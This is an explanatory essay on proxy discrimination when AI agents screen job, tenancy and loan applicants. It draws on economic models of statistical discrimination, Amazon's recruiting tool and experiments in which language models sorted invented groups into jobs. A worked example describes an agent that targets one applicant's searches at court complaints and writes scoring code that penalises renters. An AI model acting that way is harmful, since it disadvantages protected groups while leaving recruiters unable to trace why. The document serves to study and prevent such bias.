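# Preventing proxy discrimination when AI agents rank and screen people

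## What a screening agent does and what proxy discrimination is

Proxy discrimination is unequal treatment based on a seemingly neutral feature, such as a postcode or graduation year, that affects a decision at least partly because it stands in for a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race or age. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, give redlining as the classic example. After state and federal laws in the mid-twentieth century barred US banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many refused to serve areas where most residents were African American. Redlining was deliberate, but software that ranks job applicants, tenants or borrowers can produce much the same result without anyone intending it. An AI agent can also look people up while it ranks them, which brings in features that weren't on the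 application form.

### From scoring formula to agent

A fixed scoring model takes the same list of inputs for everyone (years of experience, a test result, a credit score) and combines them by a formula that its makers fitted to past data. Someone can, at least in principle, read the list, and the same inputs always give the same score. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes one vendor's predictive machine-learning system, which sorted 4 million applications to 150 employers into "recommend" and "do not recommend".

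A single call to a language model works on text instead. The prompt contains a résumé and a job description, and the model returns a score, or a ranking if the prompt contains several profiles. In one such test in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 ranked freelancers three at a time by how likely a client was to hire them. Nobody specifies a list of inputs, so a hobby, a school or a turn of phrase can change the score. But the model can use only the text in the prompt and what it learned in training.

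A screening agent uses tools to gather information on applicants over several steps, then scores, ranks or rejects them. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, reserve the word "agent" for a system that keeps a running state for each case, observes its surroundings through tools, and adapts its next step to what it finds. They point out that such a system can fail in new ways, such as missing a source in a search, relying on an out-of-date web page, or treating two people as one.

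LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, a commercial example, turns a recruiter's notes and job descriptions into a list of qualifications and flags people who meet them, according to Fortune's *No one can clearly define an AI agent* (2025). ZenML's *Building an Enterprise-Grade AI Agent for Recruiting at Scale* (2025) describes a planner that hands work to sub-agents for tasks such as sourcing, evaluation and screening. *LinkedIn Hiring Assistant 2 and the Rise of Recruiter-Side AI Agents* (2026), from the résumé-advice site Past the Bots, reports that the version released in September 2026 also retains information about how particular recruiters and companies have hired before. If so, that information also reflects their past preferences.

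For a view of the inside, Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov (2025), in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, set out a complete pipeline for hiring a Python engineer. One component extracts a profile from the résumé, a coding assignment and some written or video answers. Another searches LinkedIn, GitHub, Instagram, Telegram, X and the open web for the candidate, and writes to the candidate if it cannot tell which accounts are theirs. A scoring component then computes

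S = βT + (1 − β)C − R,

where T is technical fit, C is "culture fit", R is a penalty for risks, all three run from 0 to 1, and β sets the balance between the two kinds of fit. The ten highest scores go to a recruiter. The penalty carries full weight, so a large enough R wipes out a perfect application, and the warning signs that the system looks for include long employment gaps and a lack of public evidence for the candidate's claims. Someone who keeps off the internet can lose points for it.

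On 64 real applicants the system agreed with an experienced recruiter 57 times. Filatova and colleagues left the question of whether it treats genders and ethnicities fairly to future work. (By Zhao and Wei's strict definition it is a borderline agent, since its modules run in a fixed order and only the searching and follow-up adapt to the person.)

Switching between these designs can change who gets through, even when the underlying model stays the same. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) used constructed résumés to compare a single call with an exchange between two agents, one representing the employer and the other the candidate. Neither procedure had any information beyond the résumé and the job posting. They adjusted the cut-off so that GPT-5.5 passed about as many borderline applications either way. The single call then consistently advanced 43 of these applications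 and the exchange 36, with only 24 in common. Search agents can produce lists with no overlap at all. In *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026), a general web agent found five people for a request and a specialised agent found 46, none of whom were among the five. Gao and Jiang did no demographic analysis, so their results don't show which design is fairer. But because the design can change who advances, a clean audit of a single-call screener is weak evidence about the agent that replaces it.

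### How far each has spread

SHRM, the US association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of their HR departments, 39% used AI, and 27% of organisations used it for recruiting. Stanford HAI says 90% of US employers screen applicants with AI, which is hard to reconcile with SHRM's results, and a study of one vendor's clients could not have produced such a figure. SHRM's figure looks like the better estimate for employers. Applicants probably encounter AI more often than it suggests, because large employers receive more applications and are more likely to use AI in HR (60% of the largest organisations in the survey did, against 33% of the small ones).

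It is harder to tell how much the software decides. In a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers by the résumé company Resume Genius, 35% said their companies use AI to screen or rank applications, but only 6% said it can advance or reject people with limited human review (Bramwell, 2026, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). That 6% may well be too low. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*. Its key finding was that many employers with automated recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes this finding and adds that the employers do not realise it.

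None of these figures separates agents from simpler tools. The closest evidence is a Korn Ferry survey of more than 1,670 talent leaders, in which 52% planned to add autonomous agents in 2026, but it doesn't show how many have deployed them. The survey is reported secondhand in *AI Agents for HR and Recruiting Teams* (Clawson, 2026), on a software vendor's blog. All of these figures concern employers. *Locked Out by Big Data* (2020) already described algorithms in housing decisions, and lenders have used scoring formulas for decades, but it is unclear how many landlords or lenders now use language models or agents.

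### A dispatcher job, a flat and a loan

Suppose a freight company advertises for dispatchers, who assign drivers to jobs and talk them through the shift by phone. A thousand people apply, 700 from group A and 300 from group B. The groups could be two ethnic groups, or men and women. The company removes names and photographs from the application forms and résumés, then gives them to its agent with the job description. Nothing the agent is given states anyone's group. The agent drafts criteria, searches for public profiles, queries a mapping service, writes a few notes on each person, scores them and ranks all 1,000. A recruiter reads from the top and stops when there are enough people to interview, so an applicant ranked 600th is in effect rejected. An applicant's trace is the stored record of the agent's queries, tool results, notes and scores for that person.

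In the tenancy case, a property manager's agent ranks applicants for a two-bedroom flat. It uses the application form, a credit report and court records of evictions, and it may search for earlier addresses or social-media accounts. Only the top-ranked applicant gets the flat, so a small difference in score can decide the outcome. The US Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination against families with children, as well as discrimination based on race, sex, disability and other traits. A feature that is harmless in the dispatcher case can therefore be a problem here. For example, the number of bedrooms someone has rented before can indicate whether they have children.

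The credit case is an online lender whose agent handles applications for small personal loans. The agent reads bank transactions and a credit file, checks that the employer exists, and recommends approval or refusal and an interest rate. Discrimination can therefore affect the interest rate as well as the decision. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects marital status and age, though lenders may consider age in some ways. A lender at least learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, whereas an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done.

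### What counts as a proxy

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. A proxy is an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Almost any feature of a person fits this definition, since almost all of them correlate a little with age or sex, but a correlation alone does not make a decision unlawful.

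The law recognizes two main forms of discrimination in the decision. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a proxy. Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral practice, regardless of intent. US courts decide what counts as "unjustified" in several stages. Broadly, the employer has to show a business need for the practice, and can still lose if a less harmful one would have met that need.

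Prince and Schwarcz describe proxy discrimination as spanning the two. It occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms members of a protected group and is useful to whoever adopts it at least partly because it does so. The adopter may intend to discriminate, as with redlining, or may use a feature that helps predict something legitimate because it stands in for a protected attribute.

Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of cancer, so it would add nothing to a model that already had everyone's genetic results. The model is therefore discriminating by proxy on genetic information. It also charges Black customers more, but membership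 would probably predict claims just as well in a model that included race, so membership is correlated with race without being a proxy for it.

The same check works on the dispatcher case. In this invented example, the freight company has records on 1,000 past dispatchers, 700 from group A and 300 from group B. In group A, 70% stayed at least a year, but only 50% of group B did, because their supervisors gave them the worst shifts. Software that looks for predictors of staying finds a handful of local high schools, which 10% of group A and 60% of group B attended.

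| | Attended one of the schools | Of these, stayed a year | Attended another school | Of these, stayed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 49 (70%) | 630 | 441 (70%) |
| Group B | 180 | 90 (50%) | 120 | 60 (50%) |
| Both groups | 250 | 139 (56%) | 750 | 501 (67%) |

The schools predict who stays only because they indicate which group a person belongs to. In the bottom row, their former pupils were 11 percentage points less likely to stay, but within each group, having attended one of these schools does not predict whether a person stays.

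Suppose half of group A and 30% of group B pass a route-planning exercise. In both groups, 80% of those who pass turn out to be good dispatchers, compared with 40% of those who fail. Group B is still at a disadvantage, but the exercise predicts just as well within each group as across the two, so it measures something about the work.

Most real features fall somewhere in between. They lose part of their predictive power when group is added to the model, and formally testing how much they lose requires data on who belongs to which group. The definition is also hard to apply to agents. Prince and Schwarcz had in mind models trained to predict a particular outcome. A screening agent built on a general language model may never have been fitted to the freight company's records, and its associations between schools and reliability come from the text it learned from, so "useful" to the company is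 a poor description of such a feature. For agents, it makes more sense to ask whether the feature moves the score at least partly because it stands in for a protected attribute.

### Chosen, found, or simply different

People use the word "proxy" for three situations that call for different responses.

A manager may choose a proxy on purpose. If a manager who wants to keep group B out tells the agent to favour applicants from certain suburbs, that is disparate treatment, even though the instructions don't mention group B.

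Optimisation may also lead a system to use a proxy that nobody was looking for, as with the high schools. Prince and Schwarcz assume that an AI cannot intend to discriminate, so a claim about such a proxy will normally be one of disparate impact. But they make an exception where a person knows that the system is discriminating and keeps using it. A company that reads about the high-school result in an audit and changes nothing could fall under this exception.

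Whether better data would remove a proxy depends on why the protected attribute predicts the outcome. Sometimes the attribute is itself the cause, as with the gene for Huntington's disease. Sometimes the cause is hard to measure. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a hypothetical car insurer whose model uses purchases at a men's clothing store as a proxy for gender, which predicts claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully. Sometimes the cause is easy to measure, but the software lacks the data. If a job requires height and the system has no height data, it may use sex instead, or viewing habits that reveal sex, but it would no longer have a reason to do so once it had the heights.

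A job-related feature that merely differs between groups, like the route-planning exercise, carries weight for a different reason than a found proxy does. A table of pass rates by group cannot distinguish the two, because group B passes less often in both cases. Using the job-related feature can still be unlawful if the employer cannot justify it or has a less harmful alternative.

Four features that a dispatcher's agent might plausibly use show how this goes in practice.

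**Graduation year** is close to a pure proxy for age. Prince and Schwarcz suggest it could look useful as a rough sign of comfort with new technology. But once a model includes age, graduation year adds little information about a dispatcher, and the employment history already shows experience. The US Supreme Court made a related distinction in *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), in which an employer fired a worker shortly before his pension vested. The court held that years of service are distinct from age even though the two correlate, but that the case would be different if the employer had targeted workers by pension status on the assumption that they were older.

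**An employment gap** is harder to judge. Women take more time out to care for children, and illness and disability also cause gaps, so a penalty for gaps falls more heavily on these groups. CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* reports a poll in which 51% of employers used AI to flag "risky" applicants, such as job hoppers and people with career gaps. A gap might mean rusty skills. If so, it should predict poor work equally well for men and women, and for people who were ill and people whose employer went bankrupt. A short skills exercise would also reveal the problem directly. Without such evidence, a gap penalty looks more like a penalty for motherhood or illness.

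**Commuting distance** can be relevant, since a dispatcher on the night shift has to get to work when the buses have stopped. But it also follows residential segregation, and redlining used geography to discriminate. A useful test compares two neighbourhoods equally far from the depot, one mostly group A and the other mostly group B. If the journeys take equally long and the agent still scores residents differently for their location, it is responding to something other than distance.

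**A lifting test** is the feature that most obviously disadvantages one group, because women on average pass less often. But it is not a proxy for sex when the job is moving heavy crates in a warehouse all day, because neither men nor women can do that job if they cannot lift the crates. If a lifting test seemed to predict who succeeds as a dispatcher, which is a desk job, the most likely explanation would be that past success had depended on being a man.

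## Why hiding race or sex from the agent does not remove it from the ranking

Leaving race or sex out of an applicant's file keeps it out of the ranking only if nothing else in the file can stand in for it. If group membership helps predict job performance, software that predicts well will use features that reveal the group. Many weak features together can reveal it almost as well as a tick-box. Economists have studied this behavior in people since the 1970s. They call it statistical discrimination, which means judging a person partly by the real or believed average of the group the person seems to belong to. It requires no hostility, so the theory applies fairly easily to software.

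### How a group average enters one person's score

The standard model comes from Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*. An employer wants to know an applicant's true ability, q, but sees only a score, y, from something like a test. The score is ability plus random error:

y = q + u

Ability varies around a group mean, and the error averages zero. A very high score is therefore probably part luck, and the best estimate of the person's ability lies somewhere between the score and the group mean. Where it lies depends on the reliability of the score, γ, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability:

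γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

If ability and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate, as Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set it out, is

estimated ability = (1 − γ) × group mean + γ × individual score

Each person's estimate equals their group's average when the test is worthless (γ = 0) and does not depend on that average when the test is perfect (γ = 1).

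Suppose the average ability of would-be dispatchers is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and the weight on the test score, γ, is 0.6. One applicant from each group scores 70 on the test. The estimated ability of the applicant from A is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66, and that of the applicant from B is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 70 = 62. Despite their equal test scores, their estimates differ by four points, which can easily decide who gets an interview.

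### Twenty-five weak clues

Suppose we delete each applicant's group, A or B, from the file but leave 25 yes-or-no features, such as whether the applicant plays a certain sport, uses a certain phrase or has a certain type of email address. The two groups are equal in size. Each feature is present in 60% of A and 40% of B, and the features are independent within each group. Guessing an applicant's group from any one feature would be right only 60% of the time.

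Counting them works much better. If we guess A for anyone with at least 13 of the 25, we place a member of A correctly 84.6% of the time, which is the chance of 13 or more successes in 25 trials at 60% each. By symmetry, the rule is equally accurate for B.

Average ability is 0.846 × 60 + 0.154 × 50 = 58.5 among the people this rule places in A, and 51.5 among those it places in B. With these averages instead of 60 and 50, Phelps's formula gives estimates of 65.4 and 62.6 for two people who both score 70. The gap is still 2.8 points, so hiding the group removed less than a third of the original 4-point gap. The average gap between actual members of A and B is smaller, about 1.9 points, because the rule misplaces some people, and members of A whom it places in B now get the lower estimate too.

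| Number of features | Correct guesses | Gap left, out of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 68% | 1.5 |
| 25 | 85% | 2.8 |
| 101 | 98% | 3.8 |

These figures keep γ at 0.6 and leave out the slight evidence that a score of 70 itself gives of belonging to A. They also depend on the features being independent. Real features overlap (a person's postcode, school and place of worship tend to go together), so 25 of them would carry less information than 25 independent ones. But some real features are much stronger. The high schools in the earlier dispatcher example, which 10% of A and 60% of B attended, would alone identify a person's group correctly 75% of the time if the groups were the same size. It takes eleven of the weak features to match that.

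A model fitted to past outcomes can give each of the 25 features a small positive weight, and the total score can then track group membership without a separate step that guesses anyone's group. Someone who searches the code or the trace for the step where the agent infers race may therefore find nothing. A language model can give weight to such features without any fitting by the employer. The model tested in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* weighed skills and experience, but it also treated some features as signals of more than their direct match with the job. An agent that searches for information can find more of these features. Removing the group-related part of a feature's weight generally requires data on applicants' groups.

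### When the score is less reliable for one group

Phelps's formula can produce unequal treatment even when the groups are equally able. Aigner and Cain examined the case in which test scores are less reliable for one group, which gives that group a lower γ. They cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students.

Suppose both groups average 60, but γ, the weight given to a person's own score rather than the group average, is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. A score of 80 becomes an estimate of 76 for a member of A and 68 for a member of B, but a score of 40 becomes 44 for A and 52 for B. The differences cancel when averaged over everyone, so Aigner and Cain denied that this case amounts to economic discrimination between the groups.

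An employer who hires only from the top of the ranking never reaches the low scorers whom the formula favours. If the company interviews people with an estimated ability of at least 70, a member of A needs a score of 72.5 and a member of B needs 85. About 13% of A and 6% of B are interviewed. Aigner and Cain describe this problem but thought it more relevant to college admissions than to the labour market. It also applies to a ranked list of 1,000 applicants. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) reports a related result by Cornell and Welch that, as the number of applicants grows relative to the number of jobs, the chance that every job goes to the group with the more informative signals approaches one.

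Employers who dislike uncertainty may also mark down everyone in the group that they find harder to judge, even people with average scores. Aigner and Cain doubted that this could explain much of the pay gap between Black and white workers, partly because large firms can absorb the occasional bad hire. They put that gap at perhaps 10 to 30% for workers with the same schooling. Likewise, a screening agent that finds less information on members of one group has, in effect, a less reliable score for them.

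### Beliefs that make themselves true

Phelps took the difference between the group averages as given. Arrow (1973) and then Coate and Loury (1993) showed how employers' beliefs could create that difference. Fang and Moro work through both models. An invented example in the style of Coate and Loury's shows how this happens.

Suppose the dispatcher job is worth $10,000 more to a person than the alternatives, and a training course makes people good at it. On the company's test, 60% of trained people get a clear pass and 40% get a borderline result. Of untrained people, 20% get a borderline result and 80% fail. The company loses as much from a bad hire as it gains from a good one, so it benefits from accepting borderline applicants only if most of them are trained.

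If the company accepts borderline applicants, the course raises a person's chance of getting the job from 20% to 100%, which is worth $8,000. If it accepts only clear passes, the course raises the chance from zero to 60%, which is worth $6,000. In both groups, 70% of people can complete the course for less than $8,000, but only 30% can do it for less than $6,000.

If the company starts out optimistic about A and pessimistic about B, it accepts borderline applicants from A but requires a clear pass from B. As a result, 70% of A trains but only 30% of B does, and 82% of A's borderline applicants are trained, compared with 46% of B's. The company's expectations of both groups prove correct, and its records will show this, even though the groups started out identical.

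Hiding the group would help here if it worked. With groups of equal size, the company would see one pool in which half the people are trained. Two-thirds of the borderline applicants would be trained, so the company would accept them, and everyone would then have the stronger reason to take the course. But if other features reveal the group closely enough, the double standard can continue.

### Beliefs that are simply wrong

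In all of these models, the employer's beliefs end up accurate. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that economists had mostly assumed accurate beliefs. They reviewed papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018, and fewer than 7% allowed for inaccurate beliefs in their analysis.

Bohren and colleagues also ran a hiring experiment in which some participants, the workers, answered a set of questions. Others, acting as employers, viewed 20 workers' profiles and stated the most they would pay to hire each one. The profiles gave country, gender and age, along with trivia such as favourite drinks. Employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. When asked what they expected, the employers said they thought Americans had done much worse. A researcher who assumed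 the employers' beliefs were accurate would have attributed the lower offers to dislike of Americans. After the employers saw the true averages, their offers to the next ten workers moved in the direction of the correction.

In Phelps's terms, the employer has used the wrong group mean. If B really averages 60 but the employer believes it averages 50, an applicant from B who scores 70 gets 62 instead of 66, and the four-point loss is due entirely to the employer's mistake. A language model could easily make the same mistake, because the associations it learned in training may not be true of these applicants or this job. Telling it the right averages, as Bohren and colleagues told their employers, would invite it to use them.

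### Biased records: Amazon's recruiting tool

Software that an employer fits to its own records has another problem, which Amazon ran into about a decade ago. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported the story for Reuters, drawing on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, which looked for some 50,000 terms in résumés and rated applicants from one to five stars. The team trained the models on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

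By 2015 Amazon had realised that its recruiting tool was not treating men and women alike for technical jobs. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon made the models neutral to those terms, but could not guarantee that other terms would not have the same effect. The models gave little weight to common programming skills, because most applicants had them, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon had disbanded the team behind the tool by early 2017. It told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

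Dastin doesn't specify what outcome the models were predicting. The employer in Phelps's model knows how scores relate to true ability, but software learns how they relate to whatever the company recorded, such as managers' hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings. Suppose A and B both average 60 in true ability, but supervisors rate members of B ten points too low. With γ at 0.6, software that predicts ratings will give an applicant from A who scores 70 an estimate of 66, and an applicant from B with the same score an estimate of 56.

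Even a perfectly reliable test score would leave the applicant from B ten points behind, because the ratings would show that gap. The predictions will also look accurate to anyone who checks them against the same ratings. If the company then hides group membership, 25 features like those above will restore about seven of the ten points.

### Stereotypes from a handful of hires

A language model can also form group stereotypes when the groups do not differ and there is no biased record to copy. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a hiring game that psychologists had earlier used on people. The model acts as a consultant to a fictional town and fills 40 vacancies, one at a time. Each vacancy attracts one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model picks one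 and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded.

The jobs fall into four classes, with doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors as typical examples. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, so no choice is better than any other. Wu and colleagues ran the game 30 times for each model and style of prompt. They measured the sorting with an index that is 0 when each group's hires spread evenly over the four classes and 2 when each group gets only one class. (Technically, it is the entropy of an even spread minus the average entropy of the groups' actual job distributions, in bits.)

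Random picks score about 0.25 on this index, because 40 hires never spread perfectly evenly. People scored 0.84, and the leading models of the time averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 1.79 when it answered without reasoning first, while Qwen 2.5 72B, at 0.89 with reasoning, came closest to the human result. Wu and colleagues favour the explanation that the models explore too little. When a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, the model tends to keep hiring Tufas as doctors and gets no evidence of how the others would have done.

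For most models, a different group ended up with the good jobs in each run, which suggests that the sorting came more from early luck than from the names. Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning was more consistent across runs, so the names or their order may account for some of its score. With real labels (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and stereotyped jobs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted applicants strongly and in much the same way each time, so they were mostly reproducing old stereotypes.

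The models were also bad at finding differences that did exist. In another version, each group was best at one class of job, with a 90% success rate, and worst at another, with 75%. After 40 hires, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would (25%). Doubling the number of hires did not improve this.

Wu and colleagues tried asking the model to be fair in its decisions, telling it that it values equality and fairness, and describing the town as one that values diversity. These instructions sometimes reduced the sorting, but not nearly as much as changing the model's objective. The most effective intervention was a bonus of 1/(1 + n) for each hire, where n is the number of people from the same group already in that class of job. With the bonus, almost every model sorted less than random picks would, though Gemini remained an exception.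 A real employer would have trouble copying this, because it would need to know each applicant's group and reward the agent for acting on it, which could itself be disparate treatment. Wu and colleagues also found that the bonus lowers the number of successful hires when groups really do suit different jobs.

The game is simpler than real screening in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. In the main version, applicants have no attributes except a group label. When Wu and colleagues added age and education to a similar game about placing refugees, the index fell by an average of 0.70, although Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.7. Feedback on real hires also takes months rather than seconds, but an agent that remembers which candidates a recruiter liked, as LinkedIn's reportedly does, gets feedback sooner. Hiding race would not necessarily prevent the effect, because a school or suburb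 could replace the group label, though the experiment did not test that.

The models are all from 2025 or earlier, but that is little reason to think newer ones would do better, because within each family the newer and larger models sorted more. They also scored better on BBQ, a standard test of stereotyping that uses single questions. An auditor who tests applicants one at a time, with no history, would therefore miss this problem and might prefer the models that sort the most.

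### Is accurate statistical discrimination efficient?

Some economists call statistical discrimination "efficient" when the beliefs behind it are correct. Group membership is information, and discarding it makes predictions worse. An employer who could not tell A from B in the original example would use the overall average of 55 and give both applicants 64, underrating one by two points and overrating the other by two. Aigner and Cain even argued that paying two such people equally would discriminate against the one from the group with the higher average, who is likely to be more productive.

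Fang and Moro show that in Phelps's basic model, letting employers use group membership changes wages but not total output, because everyone works either way. It does raise output when employers have to match people to different jobs, because fewer people end up in the wrong one.

Incentives can reverse even that result. In the training example, both of the company's beliefs were accurate, yet it hired 70 good dispatchers and 6 bad ones from every 100 applicants in group A, and only 18 good ones from every 100 in group B. If the company treated B as it treats A, both the company and group B would be better off. Fang and Moro also discuss a model by Lundberg and Startz in which people invest less in skills when employers read their scores less reliably. In that model, a ban on using group membership generally raises efficiency, because training one more person costs less in the neglected group.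 Other assumptions give the opposite answer, and Lundberg and Startz warned that theirs was not a general result. So even when an employer's beliefs are true, someone still has to show that using group membership is efficient in that particular labour market.

It is also unclear how often employers' beliefs about groups are true. Aigner and Cain argued that competition would weed out employers who persistently misjudge a group. Bohren and colleagues reply that employers often get little or no feedback on their decisions, and may stop hiring from a group before they learn that they were wrong about it. This objection seems especially strong for screening, where rejections produce no feedback at all. Amazon's tool marked women down but also often recommended unqualified people, so its bias was not a side effect of accurate predictions.

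The objection from individual fairness holds even if every belief is correct. Take two people whose true ability is 70. Their scores will average 70 over many tests, so Phelps's formula will give an average estimate of 66 for the one from A and 62 for the one from B. Aigner and Cain accept this and answer that any imperfect test misjudges individuals within every group. If a company pays all graduates the same, it underpays the best of them, and few would call that discrimination between groups. They also ask why a test score should count as a person's own characteristic when group membership does not, since both merely put the person in a category with a known average.

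The formula's errors follow a pattern, unlike bad luck on a test, which can happen to anyone and which a second test may correct. An able person from group B scores four points lower than an equally able person from group A at every employer that uses the formula, and cannot do anything about the reason. Aigner and Cain themselves acknowledged that the law and good social policy need not follow the economist's definition of discrimination. The economist William Spriggs objected to the whole concept. According to Quartz, he saw it as an example of racism creeping into modern economic theory.

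Both sides of the argument have reason to want to measure individuals better. If γ rises from 0.6 to 0.9 in the original example, the gap between the two applicants shrinks from four points to one, and proxies for their group can add much less. In hiring a dispatcher, a realistic trial shift on the phones would probably help more than another search of the applicant's past.

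## How search and tools bring in new proxies

An agent that can search adds features to an applicant's file that the applicant never submitted and the employer never chose. Some of these features reveal a protected attribute more clearly than anything on the form. Researchers have demonstrated several parts of this separately, but nobody appears to have tested a hiring agent from end to end, with live searches and applicants who differ only in identity.

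### One applicant, step by step

Suppose applicant 412 for the dispatcher job belongs to group B and has answered phones for a taxi firm for six years. Her file reaches the agent without a name or photograph. To confirm her work history, the agent searches for the firm, the suburb and the dates, and finds a matching public profile that gives her name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that agents with web search can re-identify people from online profiles stripped of names.

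For most applicants, the agent next searches for the name plus "dispatcher". For applicant 412, it adds "court" and "complaint" because it has noted that her suburb has a lot of crime. These terms make the search more likely to return something negative about her. The results also bring a photograph, a surname common in group B and posts from a neighbourhood festival into the prompt, though none of these concerns dispatching.

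A mapping service returns her travel time, which may matter for night shifts. A data broker, a company that collects and sells personal records, supplies her past addresses, an estimated age and the names of the people she lives with. The agent notes that she has moved four times in five years.

The agent writes a short program to rank 1,000 people consistently. The program adds five points for a public profile that confirms the work history and deducts two for each recent change of address. Renters move more often than owners, so if members of group B are less likely to own their homes, the deduction lowers their scores more on average. The agent also keeps notes from earlier hiring rounds, including a note that a recruiter turned down two people from the same taxi firm, which mostly employs members of group B.

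A sub-agent then condenses everything into three lines, including the phrase "some instability". The agent that gives the final score receives that phrase but not the addresses behind it. A reviewing agent argues that instability is a serious fault in a night dispatcher, and the scoring agent lowers the applicant's score. A recruiter who reads the summary would have trouble connecting her low rank to her group.

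| Where a proxy can enter | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Text of the application | Demonstrated that models recognise groups; mixed results on whether scores change |
| Wording of the query | Demonstrated for people's own health and political questions; inferred for searches about applicants |
| Pages that a search returns | Demonstrated that models infer demographics from live profiles; inferred for hiring decisions |
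| Photographs | Inferred |
| Data-broker and address lookups | Inferred |
| Scoring code that the agent writes | Inferred |
| Memory of earlier cases | Demonstrated in a hiring game with invented groups; inferred for real recruiting |
| Summaries passed between steps | Demonstrated that names change the wording, with no group consistently losing |
| Exchanges between agents | Demonstrated on income and credit data, with gender stated openly |

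"Inferred" here means the argument rests on how the tool works. In the hiring game, by Wu and colleagues, models tended to keep hiring whichever group had succeeded first.

### Different evidence for different people

Unlike a fixed scoring model, an agent may find a graduation year for one applicant and a court record for another, and decide how much weight to give each. This makes proxies harder to test for. To check whether changes of address predict job performance equally well within each group, the company needs address histories for everyone. If the agent looked up the addresses of only 60 people out of 1,000, there may be too few in either group to tell. Those 60 are also not a random sample, because something earlier in their files prompted the agent to look.

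The amount of information available about people can also differ by group. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the fame of quoted authors by the number of hits for their names. On a logarithmic scale, white men averaged 5.26 and Black women 4.77, so a typical white man had about three times as many hits as a typical Black woman. Among applicants for dispatcher jobs, the gap could be larger, smaller or reversed.

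An even-handed agent could still turn such a gap into a difference in interview rates. In the earlier example of two equally able groups, about 13% of the people with reliable scores got an interview, but only 6% of those with less reliable scores did. Suppose the same rates apply to people with a full public record and people with only a résumé. If the agent finds a full record for 80% of group A and 40% of group B, it will interview about 12% of A and 9% of B, even though it uses the same average for everyone and doesn't need to guess anyone's group.

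A penalty for a lack of public evidence, like the one in the system that Filatova and colleagues built, would make this worse.

### A flat and a loan

The property manager's agent searches court records for each applicant's name. In many US courts, a landlord who files for eviction creates a record even if the tenant later pays or wins the case, and an agent that doesn't check the outcome may treat the filing as an eviction. If landlords file more readily in neighbourhoods where most tenants belong to group B, the record partly reflects where someone has lived. The agent may also confuse an applicant with someone of the same name who was evicted, which is more likely for members of group B if the group has fewer distinct surnames.

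The agent may then look up the crime rate or average income around an applicant's previous address. That would count the neighbourhood twice, once through the eviction filing and once directly. Neither figure includes race, but in a segregated city both reveal a good deal about it.

In the credit case, the lender's agent finds student-loan payments in an applicant's bank transactions, works out which college she attended and looks up how often its former students default. If the college is historically Black, her attendance strongly suggests her race, and the default rate may lower her score. Her own repayments are already in her credit file, so the college's default rate mostly adds information about other people.

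Ordinary spending can also reveal personal traits. Nursery fees suggest children, regular pharmacy bills suggest illness, and money transfers abroad suggest national origin. The closest evidence comes from advertising. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested whether Google's Gemini could infer web users' traits from the adverts they had been shown. Gemini picked the right age band for 41% of users, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common band. Bank transactions probably reveal more than adverts do, but the experiment didn't test that, or whether such inferences would change a lender's decisions.

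### What a model can infer from text

An agent can infer a lot about a person before it searches for anything. *SPARC* (2026) traces research on such inference from classifiers built to predict age and gender to Staab and colleagues (2024), who used general language models. Their dataset contained 520 real Reddit profiles that people had labelled with eight attributes. The models could infer personal information from the posts without having memorised them.

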